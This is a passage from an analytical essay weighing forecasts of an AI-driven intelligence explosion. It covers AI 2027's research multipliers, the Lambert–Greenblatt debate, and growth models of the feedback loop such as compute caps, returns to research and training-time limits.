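Thorstad's point that the slowest tasks limit the speed of the whole process applies to these multipliers. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could choose better experiments as well as run the same ones faster. Even if researchers spent half their time running experiments and AI didn't speed that up at all, research could still go more than twice as fast if they learned several times as much from each experiment.

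The reply is correct, but the forecast then depends almost entirely on research judgement. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible judgement is at least a thousand times better than the top humans'. They argue that skill among researchers varies widely with no sign of a ceiling, and that human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. They call part of this reasoning "highly speculative". The ceiling may be lower, since even an AI with excellent judgement would have to test some methods on large models.

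Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute how fast returns diminish. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that the two critics think the returns to research, *r*, are probably near or below 1 once one counts the need for experiments and data, so a software intelligence explosion would fade before it made algorithms even ten times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median *r* is about 4. They think most estimates are too low because economists measure how much less compute a new algorithm needs to match an old model, and so miss abilities that the old algorithm could not have reached with any amount of compute.

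The forecasting company FutureSearch supplied its own estimates for the supplement. Its forecasters expected the step from coder to researcher to take 0.55 years and the next step a full year, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3 years for each. They also expected superhuman coders to arrive later, citing bottlenecks in research, commercial incentives and government intervention. Their estimates still imply a very rapid acceleration once it begins.

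A different objection concerns the last row of the table. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that Kokotajlo and his co-authors treat the move from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything as one more research milestone. Sceptics think it may require data from outside AI research, which takes time to collect. The supplement allows extra time for this step, assuming that many research skills will transfer to other fields. Tadepalli's objection is a good reason to doubt the date for superintelligence, but a weaker reason to doubt the hundredfold multiplier, which comes earlier and concerns only AI research.

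The forecasters have accepted some corrections. According to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland responded to feedback in May 2025 by revising the model of when superhuman coders will arrive, which lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly. The takeoff forecast had a more serious omission, the time needed to train models. A better algorithm is of little use until someone trains a model with it, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that training time makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A three-month training run would use up half of the six-month step worked out above.

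### How the forecast has fared

None of the multipliers in the table has been tested yet. In AI 2027, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research by a factor of only 1.9 by the end of 2026, and the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Events so far can only show whether AI 2027 was about right on the period before the explosion.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, has revised its forecast repeatedly. Its *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it fully automated coding.

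*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's first assessment of its own forecast, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

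The speedup of research itself, which matters most here, was well behind the forecast. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025, so their figure for the end of that year was close to what they had originally assumed for the beginning. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of them said the grade of only 17 percent for this item mostly reflected the lower starting point rather than slow growth since. That is a fair explanation, but it also means they had overestimated the quantity on which the takeoff depends.

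In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than give it up.

By August, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in AI 2027. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was now November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. In one of their methods, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, a gain of 1 over no speedup, and that this gain doubled every five months. He put an automated coder at a twentyfold speedup, which is a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little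 over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.2 times as fast in August, near the top of the range in a METR study that he cites, the date would be about a year later.

The political predictions did worse than the technical ones. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* grades the mid-2026 chapter as more of a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects and the leading American labs had not reached the predicted level of security. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote before AI 2027.

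Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. By that standard, progress at 70 to 90 percent of the pace AI 2027 predicted is a good result for a forecast that many people, including the forecasters at FutureSearch, found far-fetched in 2025.

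Comparisons from November 2026 reach different conclusions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's report on Anthropic that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) instead compares the length of task that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long a person would need. The lengths in AI 2027 are 111 times those OpenAI found in its own internal work and 114 times Google's.

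Most of Naam's gap is between benchmarks and everyday work. Estimates based on benchmark scores for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, so AI 2027's forecast is only about three times the benchmark estimates. The larger gap still matters because Kokotajlo and Lifland used benchmark task lengths to forecast when AI would take over coding, but a laboratory's research consists of everyday work.

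Both comparisons can be right. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied. AI can also speed up research by doing many short tasks while people check the results and decide what to do next. If this is what is happening, the early speedup has come roughly on schedule, but with AI that works alone for much shorter periods than the scenario assumed.

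## Objections from people who train models

Much of the AI 2027 forecast consists of guesses about how laboratories would work with far better AI, so the opinions of people who train models carry some weight. Nathan Lambert led post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful assistant, for the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI. He now directs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open AI research, according to Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*.

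Lambert published his 2025 case against the forecast in his newsletter, Interconnects. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered it at length in the comments. He thinks a software intelligence explosion is likely and considers AI 2027 aggressive but plausible. Neither persuaded the other, but they worked out fairly precisely where they disagree.

### Benchmarks as training targets

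In Interconnects, Lambert warned against reading the almost vertical lines on many charts of benchmark scores as a sign that AI is getting better at everything very fast. Laboratories treat popular benchmarks as goals. They pay thousands to millions of dollars for new training data that looks practically identical to the test questions, though they don't train on the questions themselves. When FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two very hard benchmarks, first appeared, leading models scored 0 to 5 percent on them, and newer models soon passed 20 percent. Lambert concluded that AI researchers solve problems when they focus on them, "not really by accident".

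Greenblatt saw no conflict between AI 2027 and the claim that laboratories get good at whatever they focus on, and he had a point. If the claim is right, the forecast depends on their focusing on AI research, which they now do. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*), he says that companies are trying very hard to make their models good at AI research. Lambert (2026) seems to agree, writing in *Interconnects* in October that OpenAI and Anthropic stopped caring about public indices months or even years ago. He says they now concentrate on internal uses, such as automating AI research, and on customers who spend billions of dollars.

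A narrower version of the objection still holds, because an AI that scores well on a test of AI research may not do good research. PostTrainBench, for example, tests how well AI agents can do post-training. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), Lambert predicted that progress on the benchmark would soon become distorted. He thinks more than 90 percent of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities.

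### AI research compared with Go

Lambert argued in Interconnects that AI research is not a self-contained problem like Go, the game at which DeepMind's AlphaGo program far surpassed people. Some parts of the research have a simple score, such as a model's prediction error or the amount of text it processes per hour, but he didn't think those parts were holding progress back. He therefore expected AI to become reliable at many tasks without becoming vastly superhuman at any one of them. He also cited Allen's complexity brake, adding that each improvement matters less as systems gain more layers, such as search, code execution and memory.

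In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt answers that much of AI research can be scored. A laboratory can give a model eight chips, ask it to train a small language model or an image classifier, and reward it according to the result. It can then let the model fine-tune something larger and occasionally run an experiment at full scale. He thinks the feedback is in some ways better than in mathematics, where it's often hard to tell how close a failed proof came to working. A researcher trying to halve training time can see when she is halfway there, and separate improvements usually add up.

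He concedes that decisions about the largest experiments are the hardest to score, because a laboratory gets only a few attempts. He says people at OpenAI considered GPT-4.5, a huge training run, a bit of a bust. Laboratories can get more attempts by working with smaller models, and he thinks they already do. His partial evidence is that the price per token (a fragment of a word) has not risen much since GPT-4.

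A model could practise small experiments millions of times, as AlphaGo practised Go, and still have little practice at deciding what goes into the next big training run. Greenblatt expects skill at small experiments to carry over to those decisions and Lambert doubts it, but neither has much direct evidence.

### Data, intuition and luck

Lambert wrote in Interconnects that research could go a hundred times as fast only if inefficient computing and slow implementation were all that held it back. In his experience, researchers spend much of their effort exploring data, building intuition and launching "yolo runs", training runs based on little more than a hunch. While building the model Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also made the model better at mathematics and reasoning. He called this "a lucky find" and said that nobody could have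 reached it through step-by-step improvement.

Greenblatt replied that faster implementation is only the first stage of the forecast, and that the multipliers above 5 assume an AI that is better than people at all of AI research, including messy work with data and the search for new paradigms. That reading of AI 2027 is correct, so a critic has to argue either that nobody will build such an AI soon or that it would help much less than Kokotajlo and Lifland think.

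Lambert mostly argued that it would be hard to build. Training models to solve coding problems, he wrote, is as likely to narrow their abilities as to give them a scientist's perspective. Greenblatt guessed that people working without AI help, and with a fixed stock of chips, would need something like 3 to 10 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. He gave two reasons:

- The field went from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to GPT-4 in about ten years, and the remaining gap feels much smaller to him.
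- A laboratory can measure whether an insight improved a model and train AI on the result, at least at small scale. It can also train AI to predict how training runs will turn out.

The AlexNet comparison is weak because Greenblatt's estimate assumes a fixed stock of chips. As he acknowledges, researchers had far more compute at the end of that decade than at the beginning.

The point about measurement is better, and it somewhat weakens the Tülu 3 story. Lambert's team recognised its lucky find because the mathematics and reasoning scores went up. An AI that tried hundreds of small datasets and tested every ability after each one would presumably make such finds more often than people do. But every trial uses computing time, and there are far more possible datasets than it could try, so it would still need good judgment about which ones to test.

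Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt for the Dwarkesh Podcast, raised a different worry about data. He thinks most recent progress depends on human experts who write examples and design exercises for models, and that an AI working alone could not replace them. Greenblatt answered that laboratories spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5 percent of the economy, yet the economy would stop without oil.

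Patel is right that something can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending. But Greenblatt also argues that the exercises have improved mainly because laboratories learned which ones to build, and because AI now does much of the building. Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running an experiment that may help settle this. They are training models with today's methods on data from each year since 2019, and with the methods from each of those years on today's data.

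### Reinforcement learning in new fields

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it succeeds. Lambert argued in Interconnects that it mostly helps models think for longer about kinds of problems covered in earlier training. He thought that teaching them an entirely new field this way was an unsolved research problem. He expected progress there to resemble progress in robotics, a "slow grind" in which every machine has different controls and the real world keeps changing.

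Greenblatt mainly replied that superhuman AI researchers could solve such problems even if people would take a long time. That works only if those researchers can be built before the problems are solved. He admitted that it is "a big unknown" whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to be a good scientist.

Like Tadepalli's objection, slow progress in robotics would bear more on the date for superintelligence than on the hundredfold multiplier.

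By August 2026 Greenblatt thought that AI could match mediocre machine learning researchers, though he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that being mediocre at research "is not that helpful". In September Lambert (2026) wrote in *Where I stand on RSI* that current techniques solve problems people know how to state. In most fields where a computer can only partly check the answers, he does not think these techniques produce much ability on harder, unfamiliar problems. The two descriptions of current AI are compatible, and the men differ mainly about how it will develop.

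### Who gets the chips

Lambert's last argument in Interconnects was economic. Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 AI chips, or 4 percent, to train Llama 3. He reasoned that if a little more compute for research brought extremely rapid progress, companies would prioritize research far above serving customers. Instead, he expected research's share of compute to fall. He also thought companies so short of chips were unlikely to let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth.

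The figures for Meta are weaker evidence than they look, because they count the chips used to train one model but not those used for experiments and other research. Epoch AI estimates that such work took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

Greenblatt called the argument "somewhat wild" if one grants that the automated researchers are making very fast progress. The cost of running a model at a given level of performance was already falling by a factor of 9 to 40 a year. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips to serve customers and 40 percent for research. After a ninefold gain in efficiency, the same service would need less than 7 percent of the chips, which would free more chips than the company uses for research. If AI researchers could deliver that gain in a few months, they would soon make up for the chips they had used.

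This example leaves out demand. Customers use more AI when it gets cheaper, and many want the newest model rather than last year's at a ninth of the cost, so the freed chips may never reach the researchers. Greenblatt conceded that companies' decision not to put all their compute into research is some evidence about the returns today, though he thinks the returns could be quite different once AI does all the research.

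Later reports suggest that at least one company is betting that Greenblatt is right. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has reportedly said that automated AI research is the company's top priority by a wide margin, above making models that sell. This account is second-hand. It comes from a social media post about a podcast, and the post appears in the introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). A company could also rank research first while using most of its chips to serve customers.

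OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives firmer numbers for one part of the budget. By mid-August, the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and a member at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median member and more than $1.75 million for the one at the 90th percentile. The organisation's agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour.

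These are large sums for a company short of chips, but they cover only the agents, not the experiments. OpenAI also reports that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up a system, so Lambert's prediction that companies would not give AI free rein has held so far.

Lambert wrote in September that he still doubts laboratories can keep devoting the same share of their compute to research, particularly as they prepare to go public. Even if he is right, research may not slow much. If a company's compute triples while research's share falls from 40 to 30 percent, its researchers still have more than twice as much compute as before.

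### Where the two sides disagree

Near the end of the exchange in Interconnects, Greenblatt suggested a test for future arguments, which was to ask how much research would speed up if AI fully automated engineering and nothing else. He thinks algorithmic progress would be about 3 to 5 times as fast, and that AI 2027's figure of 5 is probably too high. Since compute would keep growing at its own pace, he put the overall speedup at perhaps 2 to 4 times. Lambert didn't give a number, but he rejected the fivefold speedup and said the rest of the forecast was "downstream" of it.

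Lambert and Greenblatt also disagree about whether current gains carry over to scientific judgement. Lambert doesn't think that getting better at code makes models much better at logic, scientific reasoning or intuition. Greenblatt agreed that this might be "a big crux", because progress would stall before AI could do all of AI research if AI is making almost no progress on those abilities and a large effort couldn't change that.

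The disagreement about judgement matters more. If automated engineering makes research three times as fast but judgement doesn't improve, the speedup stays at about three. But if an AI with excellent judgement would otherwise take five years to build, the threefold speedup cuts that to twenty months, and the later multipliers in AI 2027 become possible. So Lambert could be right that no explosion follows even if he is wrong about the size of the first speedup.

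He seems to have been wrong about the start, since METR found a roughly twofold speedup at Anthropic. Greenblatt may also have been slightly too cautious, because his range of 2 to 4 was for fully automated engineering, which hasn't happened yet.

OpenAI's figures on judgement fit Lambert's view better. High-level planning is a very small fraction of what its agents write, and researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This evidence is weaker than it might seem. Researchers may keep the planning for themselves because they enjoy it or don't yet trust the agents, and the agents have been succeeding more often at tasks of several lengths.

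### Have AI systems made discoveries?

Lambert's 2025 post in Interconnects also quoted Patel's question to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. Lambert expected the same weakness to show up in AI research.

That evidence no longer holds. In 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, using about 10,000 AI agents that ran for 88 hours. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) interviewed Brown about what the recent progress in mathematics implies for automated AI research. A Chinese news report of the interview, 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, gives Patel's estimate that the agents did as much thinking as one person would in about 4,000 years. Brown had expected a result like this around 2028.

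Mathematics is a favourable case, though. Brown says this is because mathematical progress depends almost entirely on thinking, whereas AI researchers also have to train models and wait for the results, often one experiment after another. So doing four thousand years of thinking in under four days doesn't make AI research hundreds of thousands of times as fast.

In his conversation with Greenblatt on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel added that AI had proved specific results but had not invented anything like group theory. AI research also needs some new ideas of this kind. His example was scaling laws, the discovery that models improve predictably with more compute and data.

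Greenblatt replied that AI already manages "baby's first new theory", and that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics. But ideas can be hard to think of even if, like scaling laws, they take only a few minutes to explain.

Greenblatt's better example is reasoning models. He thinks researchers could have got interesting mathematical results by training GPT-3 to reason step by step, years before anyone did it well, if they had worked out enough small details. If so, the need for careful experiments held the field back more than a missing insight did. Patel asked why the many people who were trying in 2022 had not succeeded sooner. Greenblatt blamed bugs and a shortage of compute, since with more compute researchers can get results from imperfect methods. AI could plausibly fix the bugs soon, but thinking faster would not relieve the shortage of chips.

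### Lambert's current view

Lambert has become more impressed by AI's help with research but still doesn't expect an explosion. In March 2026 he named his position "lossy self-improvement". He accepts that AI improves AI and that models are becoming central to their own development. But an explosion also requires each round of improvement to be bigger than the last, without growing losses, and he expects friction to prevent that. He thinks people will look back on progress that was "more linear than exponential".

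Much of the friction he described in Interconnects comes from the limits of automated search. When he was a doctoral student, many people were excited about AutoML, a set of methods for automatically finding good model designs, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but thinks the best researchers are valuable because they make many ideas work together, which is a different skill from improving a single score. He also expects people to keep arguing over who gets the compute, however good the models become.

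He wrote that a researcher gains a great deal from three or four agents, and some people can use thirty or forty, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. Even with 10,000 AI workers in a data centre, he added, it would be "nearly impossible to channel all of them at one problem".

OpenAI did almost exactly that with the Navier–Stokes problem a few months later. According to 许, Brown said that the agents divided up the work, checked one another and formed their own hierarchy, but also duplicated work and lost time communicating. He gave the use of many agents at most 10 percent of the credit, and the strength of the underlying model most of the rest. So Lambert was wrong about whether it could be done, but fairly close on how much it would add.

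In his September post, the fullest recent statement of his view, Lambert expects the cycle of designing and testing experiments to go ten times as fast in the near future. He doesn't expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses and building intuition, and adds that much of science consists of communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards. He sees self-improvement mainly as a way to keep progress going while each further step takes exponentially more resources.

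Lambert's concession about experiments makes his present view compatible with a speedup close to what Greenblatt expects from automated engineering, but not with a hundredfold one. Suppose designing and testing experiments becomes ten times as fast and nothing else changes. If that work originally took half of a research project's time, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. If it took four-fifths, the project goes 3.6 times as fast.

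He is less certain than he was in 2025. He concedes that laboratories may have seen "genuinely scary" breakthroughs that they haven't published, though he suspects that most of the alarm among their staff comes from watching thousands of agents work productively. He would take a runaway process more seriously if he saw foundational breakthroughs that required imagination.

### What other practitioners expect

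Several other people who build models think experiments and judgement limit the speedup, but some of them expect superhuman AI soon anyway. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says a model can write far more code than a person without making the person using it a hundred times as productive. People run into places where the model's judgement is poor or it can't check its own work. He says each new model amazes everyone, then starts to feel dumb after about a month.

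Schulman was answering Patel (2026), who asked in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* for the most likely technical reason that the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. He was not predicting that outcome. According to an AI-written summary of the episode that Lambert published, Schulman expects AI to surpass top experts at all computer-based work in three to four years.

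According to the same summary, the panelists disagreed about when AI will make AI researchers ten times as productive. Schulman said about two years, and Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra found that plausible. Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, said five to ten years, because people would still have to absorb information and decide which experiment to run next. If this tenfold gain is a labour uplift, research would go only about three times as fast under Cotra's square-root formula.

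Brown's view is similar, although he works at a company that is trying to automate its own research. In July he told The Information that he would choose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Yet in the interview that 许 reports, he said a hundredfold acceleration overnight was not the most likely outcome. He said a threefold acceleration would already be enormous, and he did not rule out anything from a 50 percent speedup to a tenfold one.

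Greenblatt's median is also well below AI 2027's figures. He said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that he expects the first year after AI fully automates AI research, perhaps around 2030 or 2031, to bring four or five years of progress at the old pace. He estimates that five years of overall progress would take roughly eight years of algorithmic progress, which makes the average research multiplier for that year about 8. He thinks that would be enough to produce AI that beats people at every job, even if research never became a hundred times as fast.

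## Mathematical models of the feedback loop

Economists have written equations for the feedback loop that Lambert and Greenblatt argue about. The equations show what would have to be true for progress to keep accelerating.

Forethought illustrates the idea with AI researchers who write papers. At first there is one researcher, who writes a paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If each later doubling also needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long. Progress accelerates as long as each doubling needs less than twice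 as many papers as the last.

### The condition for acceleration

Let *S* be the level of software, measured by how much research labour AI can supply on a fixed stock of chips, and let *E* be research effort. The standard equation comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it is

growth rate of *S* = *E*^λ × *S*^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the growth rate. λ is usually lower, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time *S* doubles, the growth rate from the same effort falls by a factor of 2^β.

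If AI does all the research on fixed chips, *E* grows in proportion to *S*, because software that is twice as efficient supplies twice the labour. Putting *S* in place of *E* gives

growth rate of *S* = *S*^(λ−β).

The growth rate rises only if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are greater than 1.

| λ | β | *r* | Time for each doubling of *S*, compared with the last | Doublings until *S* grows 100 times as fast |
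|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 29% shorter | 13 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 66 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 23% longer | never |

In the first case the growth rate is the square root of *S*, so it rises a hundredfold once software is 10,000 times as efficient. If the first doubling takes a month, this happens in less than three and a half months.

The second case also counts as an explosion, since *r* is above 1, but the acceleration is gentle. Software has to become 10^20 times as efficient before it improves a hundred times as fast. That would take only about fifteen months if the first doubling took one month, so the main obstacle is that software may not have that much room to improve.

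Even the third case can bring fast progress for a while. In one Forethought example, *r* is also 0.7 but λ is 1, so progress slows more steeply and each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. If the doubling time starts at one month, software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

The growth rate in the table measures AI's pace against its own pace at the start. A research multiplier measures it against the pace of people working from the same level of software, who would also face harder ideas. The penalty for harder ideas therefore cancels out, and the multiplier grows as *S*^λ. In the third case it rises a hundredfold after nine or ten doublings, while software improves at only a seventh of its original pace.

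This is why Kokotajlo and Lifland, who forecast research multipliers, also had to estimate how many years people would need for each step. Someone who thinks *r* is below 1 could accept their multipliers and still expect progress to slow down.

### The cap set by experiment compute

So far research effort has meant labour alone, but researchers also need chips for experiments. Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights, and with labour *L* and experiment compute *K* both starting at 1, it is

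*E* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute. At σ = 1 the function becomes the square-root formula that Cotra uses. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With *K* fixed at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise research effort above 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

| σ | Effort with 900 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Labour needed for a hundredfold effort |
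|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | impossible |
| 0.8 | 8 | 16 | impossible |
| 0.9 | 16 | 512 | about 2 million times |
| 1 | 30 | no limit | 10,000 times |

With equal weights and a fixed stock of chips, a hundredfold speedup is possible only if σ is above about 0.87. Duplicated work raises the required σ. If λ is 0.6, the cap of 512 allows research to go only 42 times as fast. The cap also depends heavily on the weights. At σ = 0.8, it rises from 16 to 256 if experiment compute has a weight of a quarter instead of a half.

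Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when software growth would explode if an AI could fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips stayed fixed. In the notation used here, their conditions are:

- **σ above 1.** Labour can stand in for experiments, so an explosion only requires λ to exceed β, as before.
- **σ equal to 1.** Only labour's share of λ counts. With equal weights, λ/2 has to exceed β, which is twice as demanding.
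- **σ below 1.** Research effort hits its cap, so β has to be negative. Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improved.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because if it held, a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without any AI researchers. One of their two estimates of σ is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The models' conditions for an explosion describe the long run, so they can make a σ slightly below 1 seem more limiting than it is. At σ = 0.9 an explosion is impossible, yet research effort could still grow several hundredfold. The models also assume that σ stays the same however much labour there is. This is a large extrapolation, because nobody has seen a laboratory with a thousand times the usual labour and the usual number of chips.

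A stronger objection to the cap is that better software also reduces the compute that experiments require. Forethought points out that if new algorithms let a laptop train a model like GPT-3, any researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Effective experiment compute would then rise with *S*, even with the same chips.

Whitfill and Wu's second version of the model shows when this objection fails. If researchers learn mainly from experiments close to the size of the latest models, the number they can run is the compute for research divided by the compute for one frontier training run. An algorithm that makes both the experiments and the frontier training runs twice as efficient doesn't change that number. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes from limited data that software alone can't drive an explosion if experiments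 have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, and that it's unclear whether they have to.

Researchers can sometimes avoid large experiments by extrapolating from small ones. According to Forethought, OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory that can work at a thousandth of the scale can run a thousand times as many experiments, but this is a one-time gain. To keep raising the cap, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating or at choosing informative experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on such improvements for their larger multipliers, and in these equations the improvements act more like extra compute than extra labour.

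### How much room software has

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens after AI automates all of AI research. They assume that 30 AI systems, each as capable as the person it replaces and thinking 30 times as fast, take over from every researcher, which gives 900 times the labour. Experiment compute stays fixed and σ is 1, so their simulation has no hard cap. They then draw three numbers at random from wide ranges:

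- **The initial speedup.** Software progress at once becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
- **The returns to research.** *r* starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This version of *r* already allows for experiment compute.
- **The distance to the limit.** Software can become 10^6 to 10^16 times as efficient before nothing more can improve it. As it approaches the limit, *r* falls steadily to zero.

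In about 60 percent of their simulations, at least three years' worth of overall AI progress happens within one year, and in about 20 percent, at least ten years' worth does. They conclude that AI progress, averaged over a year, won't be 30 times as fast without a major paradigm shift.

Most of the speed in the model's middle case comes from the initial jump. With a starting *r* of 1.2, software covers only a sixth of the distance to its limit before *r* falls below 1 and progress begins to slow. At the median values, the pace peaks only 10 to 15 percent above where it started, so a laboratory that began at 8 times the old rate would reach about 9 times. Higher values of *r* give a much sharper rise, and at the most extreme values considered, the pace goes well past a hundredfold.

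Software progress could not continue at a hundred times its recent rate for long. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, with software responsible for half of the progress. Software alone therefore contributes a factor of roughly three a year. At a hundred times that rate, it would reach the highest of their limits, 10^16, in about four months, and the lowest in about six weeks.

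The limits are partly guesses. Davidson and Houlden think that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before AI learned as efficiently as people do. They list possible gains beyond that point, such as better data and better learning algorithms, but admit that this part involves a fair amount of guesswork. They call the whole model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it leaves out radically new methods that might improve AI without large gains in efficiency.

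Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, consider how fast progress could go in principle. If effective compute doubled every day, it would grow a thousandfold in ten days instead of the about three years it would take at the recent pace, which is roughly a hundred times as fast. They think this is conceivable because developers can make and test some changes to a trained model within a day. But they estimate that software has room to improve by a factor of about 10^12, or 40 doublings, which would take less than six weeks at one doubling a day.

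### Training time and the length of each round

Training a leading model takes about three months, and the growth equation, like AI 2027's takeoff forecast, leaves this time out.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) argues that retraining delays an explosion without preventing one. A laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models better. If software efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast, a sixth doubling can halve the training time, so the whole cycle takes half as long after six doublings instead of five. Reaching a hundredfold pace would then take about 40 doublings instead of 33.

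The delay is much longer if full automation comes suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. Forethought also ran a simple model in which software starts improving about ten times as fast as today, and calculated how long it takes to reach infinity, meaning the point at which the equations break down.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With 30-day training runs at first | With 100-day training runs at first |
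|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins or laboratories can make large gains without retraining. This is a problem for the AI 2027 forecast, in which the last two steps to superintelligence take less than six months in total.

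In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop the "generation time". He argues that if this time never falls below some minimum, capability can't become infinite by any date. Only a limited number of rounds can happen before then, and each adds a finite amount, however quickly the gains grow.

He proves that capability heads to infinity in a finite time only if both of these conditions hold:

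1. The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2.
2. The gains from all the rounds together have no upper limit.

However large the gains from each round, capability can't become infinite by a finite date unless the rounds shorten fast enough. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no such date. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and capability becomes infinite within it even if the gains shrink like 1/*n*. With the standard equation, by contrast, any faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity in finite time.

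As Ord says, nobody in this debate seems to expect infinite capability, so the theorem matters mostly for what it implies about speed. He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum while each round still improves AI by the same percentage, the growth rate climbs and then levels off, and progress continues at that faster exponential rate until AI approaches some ceiling.

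Forethought puts the time between new leading models at one to two years. If each model brought the same proportional gain as before and training still took three months, progress could be only about four to eight times as fast. A hundredfold speedup would require a new model every four to seven days.

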